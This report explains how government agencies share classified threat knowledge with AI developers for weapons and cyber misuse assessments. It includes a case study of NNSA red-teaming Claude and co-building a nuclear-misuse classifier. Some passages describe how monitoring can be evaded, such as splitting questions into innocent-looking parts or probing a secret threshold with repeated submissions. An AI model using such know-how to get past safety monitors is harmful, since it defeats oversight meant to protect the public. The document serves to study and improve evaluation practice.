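# How governments bring classified threat knowledge into AI developers' misuse assessments

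## What does a government know about misuse that an AI developer cannot?

Companies that build advanced AI models assess, usually before release, whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Much of the knowledge behind these assessments comes from published science, reports on past attacks and outside specialists, but some of it is secret. Intelligence services have information about groups that want such weapons, and nuclear-armed states keep their weapon designs secret. Since about 2024, officials in the United States and Britain have worked with AI companies to bring some of this knowledge into the assessments.

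Four government bodies are central to this work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The US Commerce Department runs an AI testing centre, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. This report uses the name CAISI from here on. CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

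### Threat models, tests and uplift

A threat model is an explicit account of who might misuse an AI system, what harm they might cause, what steps they would take, and where the system would help them. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explains that the company needs threat models to know which capabilities to test for. The company then builds tasks that stand in for those capabilities and sets a score at which misuse becomes possible. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), uses the term "threat profile" for much the same thing.

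A misuse assessment is the developer's judgement, based on a threat model and tests, of how much its model would help someone cause serious harm. The assessment measures uplift, which is the extra chance of success, or the saving in time or skill, that a model gives a malicious user over the other means they have. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, likewise measures a model's help to non-experts against "other baseline resources" in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

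*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main kinds of test: automated question sets, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and try to get harmful help from a model. In an uplift trial, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, one group works on a task with the model while another has only existing tools such as internet search, and the difference between their results is the uplift. All three need a threat model first, because someone has to choose the questions, the attack to play, or the task and the participants, and a trial with biology students measures uplift only for people like them.

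### What is public and what is secret in each part

The six parts of a threat model are the actor, the aim, the steps, the bottleneck (the step where the actor is most likely to fail), the AI model's contribution, and the harm.

Developers can describe types of actor from public material. For chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute draft gives three illustrative profiles of non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. For hacking, defenders already sort attackers by motive and sophistication. But companies don't know which real groups are attempting misuse now, what those groups have acquired or where they are stuck. Intelligence services collect that information and seldom publish it. The draft describes government information on threat actors, past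 incidents and emerging scenarios as "essential for comprehensive risk assessment" in chemistry and biology.

Developers are partly responsible for the gap in their knowledge. Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that assessments before release routinely leave assumptions about the actor implicit or inconsistent. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes, including prior knowledge, money and time horizon, which a developer could fill in from published research on terrorism and security. This works better for amateurs than for governments, because there is little public information on state weapons programmes. Zhang also cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out its Claude Opus 4.6 model helping "moderately-resourced state programs" towards weapons of mass destruction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),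 a review by more than 100 independent experts, the relevant data are often classified, particularly on how state actors use AI. (Classified information is information the state has formally marked secret and shares only with cleared people who need it for their work.) As models improve and concern shifts from novices to states, assessments depend more on knowledge of the actors whom intelligence services see best.

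Past attacks and extremists' statements are public evidence of what attackers want, and an intelligence service may also have intercepted plans. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute draft also counts motivation as a barrier, because some people never attempt an attack if they expect to fail or fear that investigators will trace it to them. A model that made an attack look manageable could change their minds. Neither a developer nor an intelligence service can easily count these people.

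How much a developer can learn about the steps involved in misuse depends heavily on the field. Hacking is the most open, because security researchers publish catalogues of attackers' techniques and public advisories describe how particular groups work. The main gap in this public knowledge is zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Judging by grey-market prices, they are probably still too expensive for many attackers. Intelligence agencies also look for zero-days and may keep the ones they find secret. An agency could therefore test a model on a real flaw that is not in the model's training data, whereas a test built on published flaws may partly measure memory. A developer can partly get round this by having its model search real software for new flaws.

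Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. The facts of weapon design are secret by law, so a company cannot openly write an answer key for the questions that matter most. Anthropic says this sensitivity makes nuclear risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone. Chemistry and biology fall in between. Much of the science is in journals, but the draft advises developers to be careful about publishing detailed scenarios, steps in an attack or routes to a chemical or biological agent. A company that follows this advice also keeps its best threat models from other companies.

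The most useful secret a government holds about bottlenecks may be a record of what failed. A state that ran a weapons programme, or inspected someone else's, can know which steps delayed trained teams for years and which gave no trouble, whereas scientific papers mostly report what worked. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists malicious actors' "technical bottlenecks" among the evidence on biological weapons that its holders keep confidential. More of the evidence on hacking is public. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, calibrates its model of cyber risk with public data on incidents and with tests on simulated networks.

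An AI developer knows best what its model contributes to misuse. It has the model itself, including versions without safeguards, and it can watch for misuse on its own service. But its tests can draw only on open knowledge. For chemical weapons, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) relies on a public set of questions that leaves out information too sensitive to release. Beam's developer therefore treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge, not a direct test of the ability to make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who want something closer to practice often use harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria, because a realistic trial could breach national security law or the weapons treaties. Someone who knows the real task would have to judge whether the stand-in is difficult at the same steps,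 and the draft suggests asking scientific and national security experts.

Estimates of harm from misuse start from the harm that attacks cause today. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits cyber risk into the number of actors, how often they attack, the chance that the steps succeed, and the damage when they do. AI could affect several of these at once. In the paper's example for attack frequency, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's working time, so each attack takes 0.8 times as long and the attacker can mount 25% more of them. Firms and agencies publish figures on cyberattacks that can be used as a baseline for such estimates. Chemical and biological attacks are rare, so there is little past data on them, and a government's studies of how well its defences would hold may be secret.

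### Why the hard step matters

An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to know which step of an attack is the bottleneck. An attack has four steps, and the attacker has a 0.9 chance of completing each of three of them and a 0.1 chance of completing the other. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the four.

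| What the model does | Calculation | Chance that the attack succeeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no help | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 7.3% | none |
| Makes one easy step certain | 1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 8.1% | up 11% |
| Makes all three easy steps certain | 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 | 10% | up 37% |
| Doubles the chance at the hard step | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 14.6% | up 100% |

Raising the chance of success at one easy step from 90% to 100% increases the overall danger by a ninth, while raising it at the hard step from 10% to 20% doubles the danger. A developer who tested the steps separately, without knowing which was hard, would record the same ten-point gain in both cases. Worse, a developer who tested only the easy steps would find nothing wrong with a model that helped only at the hard one.

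The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes two ways of testing that depend on this knowledge to different degrees. A bottleneck assessment tests one capability that experts believe is holding attackers back, so its value depends on whether they are right. A threat simulation, which takes far more work, has people carry out a long stretch of the attack in a safe form, with and without the model. It can reveal the hard step even if no one identified it beforehand, provided the simulation includes that step and makes it realistically hard.

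The bottleneck also depends on the actor. A specialist with a 0.8 chance at the hard step would complete the same attack 58% of the time, and even perfect help with that step would raise this only to 73%. If the original attacker could make ten independent tries at the hard step, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the whole attack would succeed about 47% of the time without any help from AI. Patience and money can substitute for skill, so intelligence about a particular group could change which test a developer ought to build.

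### Reasons to expect less from secrets

Most claims that governments know more about misuse come from governments and companies that work with them, and there are good reasons to discount these claims somewhat. Much weapons science is already public. According to an October 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), protocols for developing biological weapons may already be available online, and AI systems can provide information that is more detailed, more accessible or tailored to the user. A developer can measure that kind of help without a security clearance.

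Laboratory skill may matter more than information. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) excludes people with no technical training from its tests because they could not act on a model's instructions and would face barriers that compound at each stage. If that is right, a developer may learn more from a trial with novices in an ordinary laboratory than from classified files. The framework also excludes medium- and high-skilled actors because they could plan or carry out an attack without the model. That choice is open to dispute, but a developer that accepts it has much less use for intelligence on state programmes than one that, like Anthropic with Opus 4.6, worries about helping such programmes.

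Governments' records may also be out of date. They describe programmes in which states paid trained scientists to work for years, and a small group with a current AI model might work differently. The U.S. AI Safety Institute draft acknowledges that new capabilities, especially in biological design, are hard to assess because there is no baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update points to automated laboratories and AI tools that may spread skills whose scarcity used to be a barrier. If a different step becomes the hardest, old records could mislead a developer. The developer may also notice the change before any official does, because it sees people use its model every day.

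Many assessments can also do without a detailed threat model. The draft considers one necessary mainly where a model may extend what malicious actors can do, and otherwise recommends comparing the model with those already in use. Beam's developer made this comparison for biological weapons and rated the risk "Limited" because Beam did not materially add to what open-weight models, which anyone can download, already provide. The comparison requires no secret information, but it does not show how dangerous the downloadable models are.

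The case for government knowledge is strongest for nuclear weapons, where the law rules out an open alternative. It is narrower for hacking, where it rests on undisclosed flaws and intelligence about state groups. Biology is the hardest to judge because the records that would show whether the bottleneck is secret knowledge or skill are confidential.

### Learning about the model and learning about the threat

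When a government works with a developer, the government may learn about the model, the developer may learn about the threat, or both. Public announcements often don't distinguish between these. The agreements that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Officials can use that access to learn what a model does and warn colleagues elsewhere in government, without the company learning anything about any adversary.

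Britain's AI Security Institute intends its safeguards work both to help governments understand AI's risks better and to help developers make their systems more secure. Even when the institute helps developers, it may not give them any knowledge of a threat. If testers find that a certain way of phrasing a request defeats a model's safeguards, they have learned something about the model, and the company can fix the weakness without knowing who would have used it or for what.

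The difference is clearest in tests with secret content. Cleared experts can write questions from classified knowledge, put them to a model, and tell the company only whether the answers were worrying. The company then has a result shaped by that knowledge but still could not design the next test itself. In November 2024 Axios reported that NNSA was red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quoted Marina Favaro, the company's national security policy lead, on the government's "unique expertise" for such evaluations. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders could not tell how much of that expertise had reached the company. NNSA later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for nuclear misuse, written so that staff without clearances could use it.

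## What do secrecy rules allow officials to tell a company?

How much US officials can tell an AI developer depends first on the kind of information they hold. Most secret intelligence is classified under a presidential order. Nuclear-weapons information, known as Restricted Data, comes under a stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Officials may share a third kind, controlled unclassified information, only under stated restrictions.

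| | Classified under the presidential order | Restricted Data | Controlled unclassified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Information whose release could damage national security | Data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and on producing and using the nuclear material | Government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects |
| Can it include a company's own work? | Only if the company did the work for the government, or the government controls it | Yes | Only if the company did the work, or holds the information, for the government |
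| Who may read it | Cleared people who need it | Cleared people who need it | People whom the restrictions allow, without a clearance |

### When information becomes classified

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains the main rules, and the government's industrial security regulations still cited it as an authority in July 2026. Under the order, an authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and it falls into one of eight categories. These include intelligence sources, the vulnerabilities of systems, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if "serious damage", and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage".

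To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know". A cleared engineer who works on an AI company's biology tests therefore has no right to see a file on foreign hackers. Even an official who has read the file may need permission from the agency that produced it before passing it on. When several agencies test a model together, an expert from one may therefore know something that only another can release.

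Anyone who rewords or summarises classified information must carry its classification over to the new text. But officials must also, "whenever practicable", move a small secret portion into a separate addendum or write a version at the lowest possible level, including an unclassified one. A briefing or list for an AI company can be such a version. In an emergency, an agency head can disclose secrets to people without clearances, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Officials might use that power to warn a company about an attack in progress, but it doesn't cover routine tests before a model's release.

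Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and if disclosing that connection would damage national security. Suppose government biologists write 300 questions that a student could answer from textbooks, and 120 of them concern the same stage of making a weapon. Anyone who reads the whole set can guess which stage the biologists think is hardest, so officials could classify the set even if each question is unclassified.

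Test results can have the same problem. A table of a model's scores by topic shows which topics officials chose to test and where the model would help a malicious user most. A single overall score reveals much less, but it is also less useful to the engineers who have to fix the model. Questions that a company writes itself from textbooks are mostly outside this rule, since the government doesn't own or control them. It is harder to tell whether the rule covers questions that company staff and officials write together.

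### Restricted Data and a model's answers

Information about nuclear weapons can be classified even if the government does not own it. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The Energy Department presumes that new information fitting this definition is classified until the head of its classification office decides whether it is. This is why people call such information "born secret".

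Much nuclear knowledge is still open. The department generally presumes that basic physics, the general theory of how factories produce nuclear material, and the broad effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified. It presumes that detailed weapon designs and details of the critical steps in producing the material are classified. Officials must also consider whether the information would help terrorists build a weapon, and whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would look absurd.

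An AI model could combine public facts into a correct design detail that appears nowhere in its training data. Under a literal reading of the definition, that detail would be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. But a separate rule covers information that private parties generate without a government contract. Only the Energy Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can classify such information as Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing and publish a notice, which need not give any details. If that rule applies, the status of a model's answer is unsettled until one of them acts. The regulations define a "person" who generates information as an individual, a company or another entity, so the developer or the user would presumably be responsible for the answer.

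The law on combining facts fits AI models unusually well. Nuclear officials distinguish association from compilation. In association, two or more unclassified facts make a classified statement when someone joins them in a particular way. In compilation, a large collection becomes sensitive through its selection, arrangement or completeness. A model that reasons from one open fact to another may be making an association, and a good set of test questions may be a compilation. When officials classify a document as a compilation, they do not mark which parts are secret, so nobody can remove only the secret questions and give a company the rest.

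A developer may also be unable to find out whether its model's answer was right. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that suspected Restricted Data in open literature is accurate or secret, because their comment could do more harm than the original publication. The rule mentions only open literature, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's answers, since an expert who told an uncleared engineer that one was correct would be confirming a secret.

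These rules can also slow a test down. If existing guidance doesn't cover an item, the classification office has 30 days to check whether it is already classified and 90 days to report a new decision. Until the office decides, anyone holding the item must protect it as at least Secret. An AI company that releases a new model every few months could spend much of the time between releases waiting for a ruling on one of a model's answers. Anyone who wants to publish material that may contain Restricted Data must have the department review it first, which would include a company's own report on its tests of a model's nuclear knowledge.

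As of August 2026, the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations had not changed since 2023. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made these regulations, and those on protecting Restricted Data and granting permits to see it, lapse after five years unless the Energy Secretary extended them. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July 2026 after objections, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the regulations expired, nuclear secrets would remain secret under the Atomic Energy Act, but officials would lose the procedures for deciding doubtful cases, such as the 90-day limit.

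### Clearing a company and its staff

A company needs clearances to see the classified information itself, and it cannot get them just because the information would improve its tests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, access must meet "a legitimate USG [US government] or foreign government need". The regulation also bars employees from access until both they and the company have been cleared.

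A company does not have to be a paid supplier to receive classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) covers cooperative research agreements as well as ordinary contracts. A federal laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but no money under such an agreement, so a developer that tests models jointly with the government could qualify. Agencies can also give an individual access outside the contractor programme.

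Foreign ownership is a more serious obstacle. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if officials find that a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence, they must treat it as ineligible until it has put suitable protective measures in place. Companies report their foreign ties on a nine-question form, which the government revised in February 2026. A "Yes" to any question opens a review, according to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, an article on a recruitment site for cleared workers. Jones notes that the company can still hire cleared people, but they can't see classified material until the review ends favourably. This is a practical concern for large AI developers because they have taken money from foreign sovereign wealth funds.

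For some foreign-controlled firms, an agency has also had to decide that giving them access is in the national interest. When the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the US classification system, asked for comments on its rules in 2017, companies and law firms strongly recommended abolishing this requirement.

Only US citizens can normally hold a security clearance, although the government can give a non-citizen limited access to classified information in rare cases. AI companies recruit researchers worldwide, so officials may be unable to tell the person who knows a model best what is wrong with it. A company also needs approved rooms and computers. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum replaced earlier directives on the security of government systems that handle classified information and put the NSA in charge of those systems' cybersecurity, according to the law firm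 Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

Developers have disclosed some use of staff with security clearances. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that cleared researchers would advise on AI safety in nuclear-security work at the US national laboratories. That work concerned how the laboratories would use OpenAI's models, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the same researchers helped it assess misuse by outsiders.

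Controlled unclassified information avoids most of these obstacles. In July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations defined it as information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to control. The definition excludes information that a company holds in its own systems and that did not come from the government. An official could therefore send a controlled list of warning signs to engineers without clearances, and the company's own research on the same subject would remain free of controls. The engineers could use the list, but the company might not be allowed to print it in a safety report or show it to an outside reviewer.

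### Five ways to pass on knowledge without the secret

Cleared officials can test the model and send the company a summary. The company learns that its model has a weakness, roughly where it lies, and how seriously the officials take it, but not the questions or how the testers marked the answers. If the officials report "concerning" help with one stage of an attack, the company can train the model to refuse the whole subject, but the model may then refuse many harmless questions because the company doesn't know which answers caused the concern. The company also can't check for marking errors or repeat the test after a fix without going back to the officials.

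Officials can instead write a list that they are free to share, such as NNSA's warning signs for nuclear misuse. The company's staff can use it to write test questions and train a classifier (an AI system that labels text, here to flag possible misuse), then apply both to later models. The company still can't know why an item is on the list or how much weight it deserves. It can't tell what officials left out, which may include the best indicators, because a very specific warning sign can reveal the secret behind it. A model that does well on every listed item might still help with an omitted one. The list also goes out of date, and the company can't update it from secret sources.

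A company can employ cleared staff, who can read the intelligence and question the officials who produced it. Of the five ways, this gives a developer the most knowledge of the threat. However, a cleared employee may want uncleared colleagues to spend a month testing one step of an attack but be unable to explain why, and sometimes even the request would reveal the secret. Managers then have to trust her judgement when they decide whether to delay a release. A second cleared employee could challenge her conclusions, but most of the company and nearly all outside experts could not. The company also loses access to the knowledge when its cleared staff leave.

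Officials and the developer can build an unclassified stand-in for the secret test, like the harmless laboratory tasks that researchers already use in place of weapons work. The developer can then run the complete test on every new version of its model, check the results in full, and perhaps publish the test. However, it cannot check whether the stand-in resembles the real task, because that information may also be classified.

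Officials can check how closely the stand-in matches the secret version by running several models through both. If five models rank in the same order on each, that is some reassurance, since two unrelated rankings would agree only once in 120 times. The match can weaken later if a developer trains a model on tasks like the stand-in, which can raise its score without changing its ability at the real task. Only someone with the secret version would notice.

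The least informative method is a secret threshold, where the government tests the model and tells the developer only which side of the threshold it falls on. The developer doesn't learn how close the model came, which ability decided the result or whether the test had errors, and it can't reproduce any of the testing. US policy moved toward this method for hacking in June 2026, when the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) directed agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities.

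Repeated pass-or-fail verdicts can reveal a secret threshold. Suppose a developer has its own test, scored from 0 to 100, which closely tracks the government's, and can submit as many versions of a model as it likes. Each verdict on a well-chosen version rules out half of the remaining range, so seven submissions would locate the threshold to within one point (100 ÷ 2⁷ is about 0.8). Officials who want to keep the threshold secret therefore have reason to limit submissions or change the test, but either step would also make it harder for an honest developer to find out whether a fix worked.

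### Earlier attempts in cybersecurity

The US government has faced the same problem with the companies that run power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure. Under the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme, the Department of Homeland Security gave classified signs of attack to cleared security providers, which used them to block dangerous traffic for their customers without showing them the classified material. In the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, electricity companies sent data on their network traffic to a national laboratory, where analysts compared it with classified intelligence and sent back alerts. In both programmes, people with clearances used the classified information on the companies' behalf. An AI equivalent might be a cleared testing firm that served several developers.

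The Code of Federal Regulations also allows officials to share classified information directly with infrastructure companies under a "critical infrastructure protection program". The Secretary of Homeland Security chooses which people and organisations can receive it, and could in principle choose an AI developer.

Companies have long wanted this kind of help. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed them in 2010 for *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, they expected timely warnings they could act on, access to classified information, and the clearances to read it. By 2023, GAO found 14 federal agencies using 11 methods to share information on cyber threats, but 13 of the 21 federal and non-federal bodies in that review still named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a challenge, according to MSSP Alert's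 *GAO Warns Information Sharing Needed to Defend Critical Infrastructure from Cyber Attackers*. Ten complained that information arrived late, and nine that they couldn't act on it.

One response was to share warnings without the classified details. According to PubKGroup, Karen Evans planned reports of this kind when she became head of the Energy Department's cybersecurity office. They would tell companies what to do about a threat, and staff would not necessarily need clearances to read them. GAO noted in 2025 that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber-defence agency, had also planned to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of warnings held in classified systems.

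Energy Department officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that the department also authorised clearances so that it could share classified warnings with companies. In the same evaluation, the office followed up an earlier complaint about the quality of warnings from the intelligence agencies. The quality problem had eased, but the active feed from the agencies' sharing tool had stopped.

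Cyber defence is in some ways an easier case than weapons misuse. A warning can be as simple as the internet address of an attacker's server, which a company can block without knowing how an intelligence agency found it. If the warning is good, the company may soon see the block stop real attacks. But if officials warn a developer that one step in making a weapon is harder than it looks, the warning is useful only to someone who understands that step. Attempts are also so rare that the developer could wait years to find out whether the warning was right.

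## How did US nuclear-weapons experts test Claude and help build a filter for it?

NNSA staff with security clearances tested Anthropic's Claude models in secret and reported back to the company in general terms. They later wrote a list of warning signs, which Anthropic turned into a classifier that monitors real conversations.

### Testing in a Top Secret environment

The tests began in April 2024. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to work with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. In its system cards, the reports it publishes on each new model's abilities and safety tests, the company dates the formal partnership to February 2024. Getting from the agreement to a first test therefore probably took about two months.

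NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet. By November 2024 it had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme that was to run until February 2025, according to Axios. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, said the government needed to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

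The secrecy rules make a secure copy of the model almost unavoidable for this kind of test. An expert who wants to know whether Claude can help with a hard step in making a weapon has to ask about that step, and the question may be secret. On the public version of Claude, the question would end up on a company's ordinary servers. The answer might also contain a correct design detail, which could be Restricted Data. On a secure system, the experts can ask directly and keep the whole exchange. But Anthropic's uncleared engineers can't read it, so they have to rely on NNSA's description of a weakness and ask the agency to test any fix.

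In at least one case, testing continued after the model's release. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and NNSA was still testing it five months later. If the experts had found something alarming, Anthropic could have added safeguards or withdrawn the model, but the public would already have had access for months.

### What NNSA tells the company

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic says NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive nuclear information. The card does not describe the metrics, which could be a single rating of concern or a set of scores by subject. Anthropic does not publish the results. In 2024 it told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, which it could have done without publishing the findings.

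Anthropic depends heavily on these reports because it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. For biology, the company's document on Opus 4.6 describes an uplift trial in which 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours for a design task. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the group without it, and an outside biologist can read the method and dispute the conclusion. The same document has only one paragraph on nuclear risk, which describes the partnership and gives no findings.

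That paragraph is almost the same in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model in the series, but Anthropic's overall judgement changed. The company considered current models "significantly far away" from being able to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons when it assessed Opus 4.5, but said only that they fell short of that level when it assessed Opus 4.6. All the test results it published in support were about biology, so readers can't tell whether NNSA's findings played any part in the change.

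Later in 2026, Anthropic's system cards no longer had a nuclear section. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists evaluations of chemical and biological risk in its contents but has no section on nuclear or radiological risk. The same is true of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. Anthropic's weapons thresholds for these models, CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons.

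The section may be absent because Anthropic reports on nuclear risk elsewhere, now gives it a lower priority, or no longer receives NNSA's results. Salem (2026) reported in March, in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. But the missing section does not prove that the tests stopped.

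### From a list of warning signs to a filter

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began working on safeguards. NNSA used what it had learned to draw up a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team, so the company learned about the threat as well as its own model. Anthropic described the process in August 2025 but did not publish the indicators.

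Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier, which labels conversations as they happen. The company compares it to the spam filter in an email inbox. The hardest part, by its account, was not the engineering but finding a way to check the result, because each side had evidence that it could not show the other. NNSA had nuclear secrets, and Anthropic had its users' private conversations. They used synthetic prompts instead, which are artificial messages written for the purpose. The process went as follows:

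1. NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used the examples to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label.
3. Anthropic ran the classifier on the prompts and sent NNSA the results.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

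This protected both sides' information but limited the test. It could use only examples that NNSA was free to share with Anthropic, so it probably left out any warning sign too secret for the list. To check whether the classifier catches people who show such signs, NNSA could run it on secret prompts in a secure environment and give Anthropic a single detection rate. Anthropic's account does not mention such a check.

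The repeated cycle may also have made the classifier look better than it was, because engineers who correct a classifier's mistakes on a set of prompts can expect it to do better on those prompts than on new ones. Engineers usually guard against this by holding some prompts back for one final test. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* describes the synthetic prompts as material for both training and testing the classifier, and Anthropic did not say whether it had held any back.

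### What the test figures imply

In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The tests used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmful, but the percentages imply that about 73% were. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These errors made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 0.73. In a set of 300, that is roughly 220 harmful prompts and only 80 benign ones, with about 11 of the harmful prompts missed.

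The 220 harmful prompts were not a random sample of what malicious users would write. If they had been, the true miss rate would probably be between about 3% and 9%. A person who wants to avoid attention may split a question into innocent-looking parts or claim to be a student, and the published figures don't show how many of the prompts did this.

There is much less evidence on false positives. The classifier flagged none of the 80 benign prompts, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign conversations would have about a 5% chance of the same result (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only false-positive rates above about 3.7%. The true rate could be far lower, but the test was too small to show it. Anthropic nonetheless took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

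Even a low false-positive rate matters because benign conversations greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful (these numbers are invented). The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. For each false-positive rate, the table shows how many benign conversations the classifier would also flag, and how many benign prompts it would have to classify without error in a test to rule out a higher rate.

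| False-positive rate | Benign conversations flagged | Flags that are really harmful | Error-free benign prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 1 in 390 | 80 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 | 30,000 |

At a rate of 3.7%, reviewers would have to read about 390 flagged conversations to find each harmful one. A test with several thousand benign prompts would have been much more informative and need not have been expensive. Homework questions and discussions of reactor policy contain no secrets, so Anthropic could have written most of the prompts without NNSA's help and asked the agency to judge only the borderline ones.

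The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. Axios first reported the 5.2% as the share of benign conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful, and later corrected the story. In the invented example, that mistake would mean reporting 52,000 false alarms instead of about five missed conversations.

### The filter in real conversations

Anthropic added the classifier to its safeguards as an experiment and ran it on some of Claude's traffic. It soon produced false positives. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

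A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, corrected these errors by reviewing flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that the conversations were harmless discussions of current events. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data can't easily capture, and that several safety tools together are more precise than one.

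A larger test might not have caught this problem, because prompts written before a news event can't include the questions people will ask about it. The 3.7% limit applies only to conversations like those in the test, so the rate could exceed it for a few weeks when nuclear weapons are in the news.

In the invented example, suppose the second step cleared 99% of the 37,000 false alarms and none of the real cases. About 370 false alarms would remain alongside the 95 harmful conversations, so about one in five of the conversations left for reviewers would be harmful. Reviewing conversations together helps clear false alarms when thousands of people ask about the same event, but it could also clear a malicious user whose questions resemble theirs. Anthropic published no error rates for this step.

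The evidence that the classifier catches harmful conversations outside the synthetic test comes from Anthropic's own staff. Some of its red-teamers, who didn't know that the company had deployed the classifier, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. They had no reason to make the prompts easy for it to recognise, but also no reason to try to evade it, as a real weapons developer would. Anthropic didn't report how many prompts the red-teamers sent, or describe any case of the classifier catching an outsider seeking help with a weapon.

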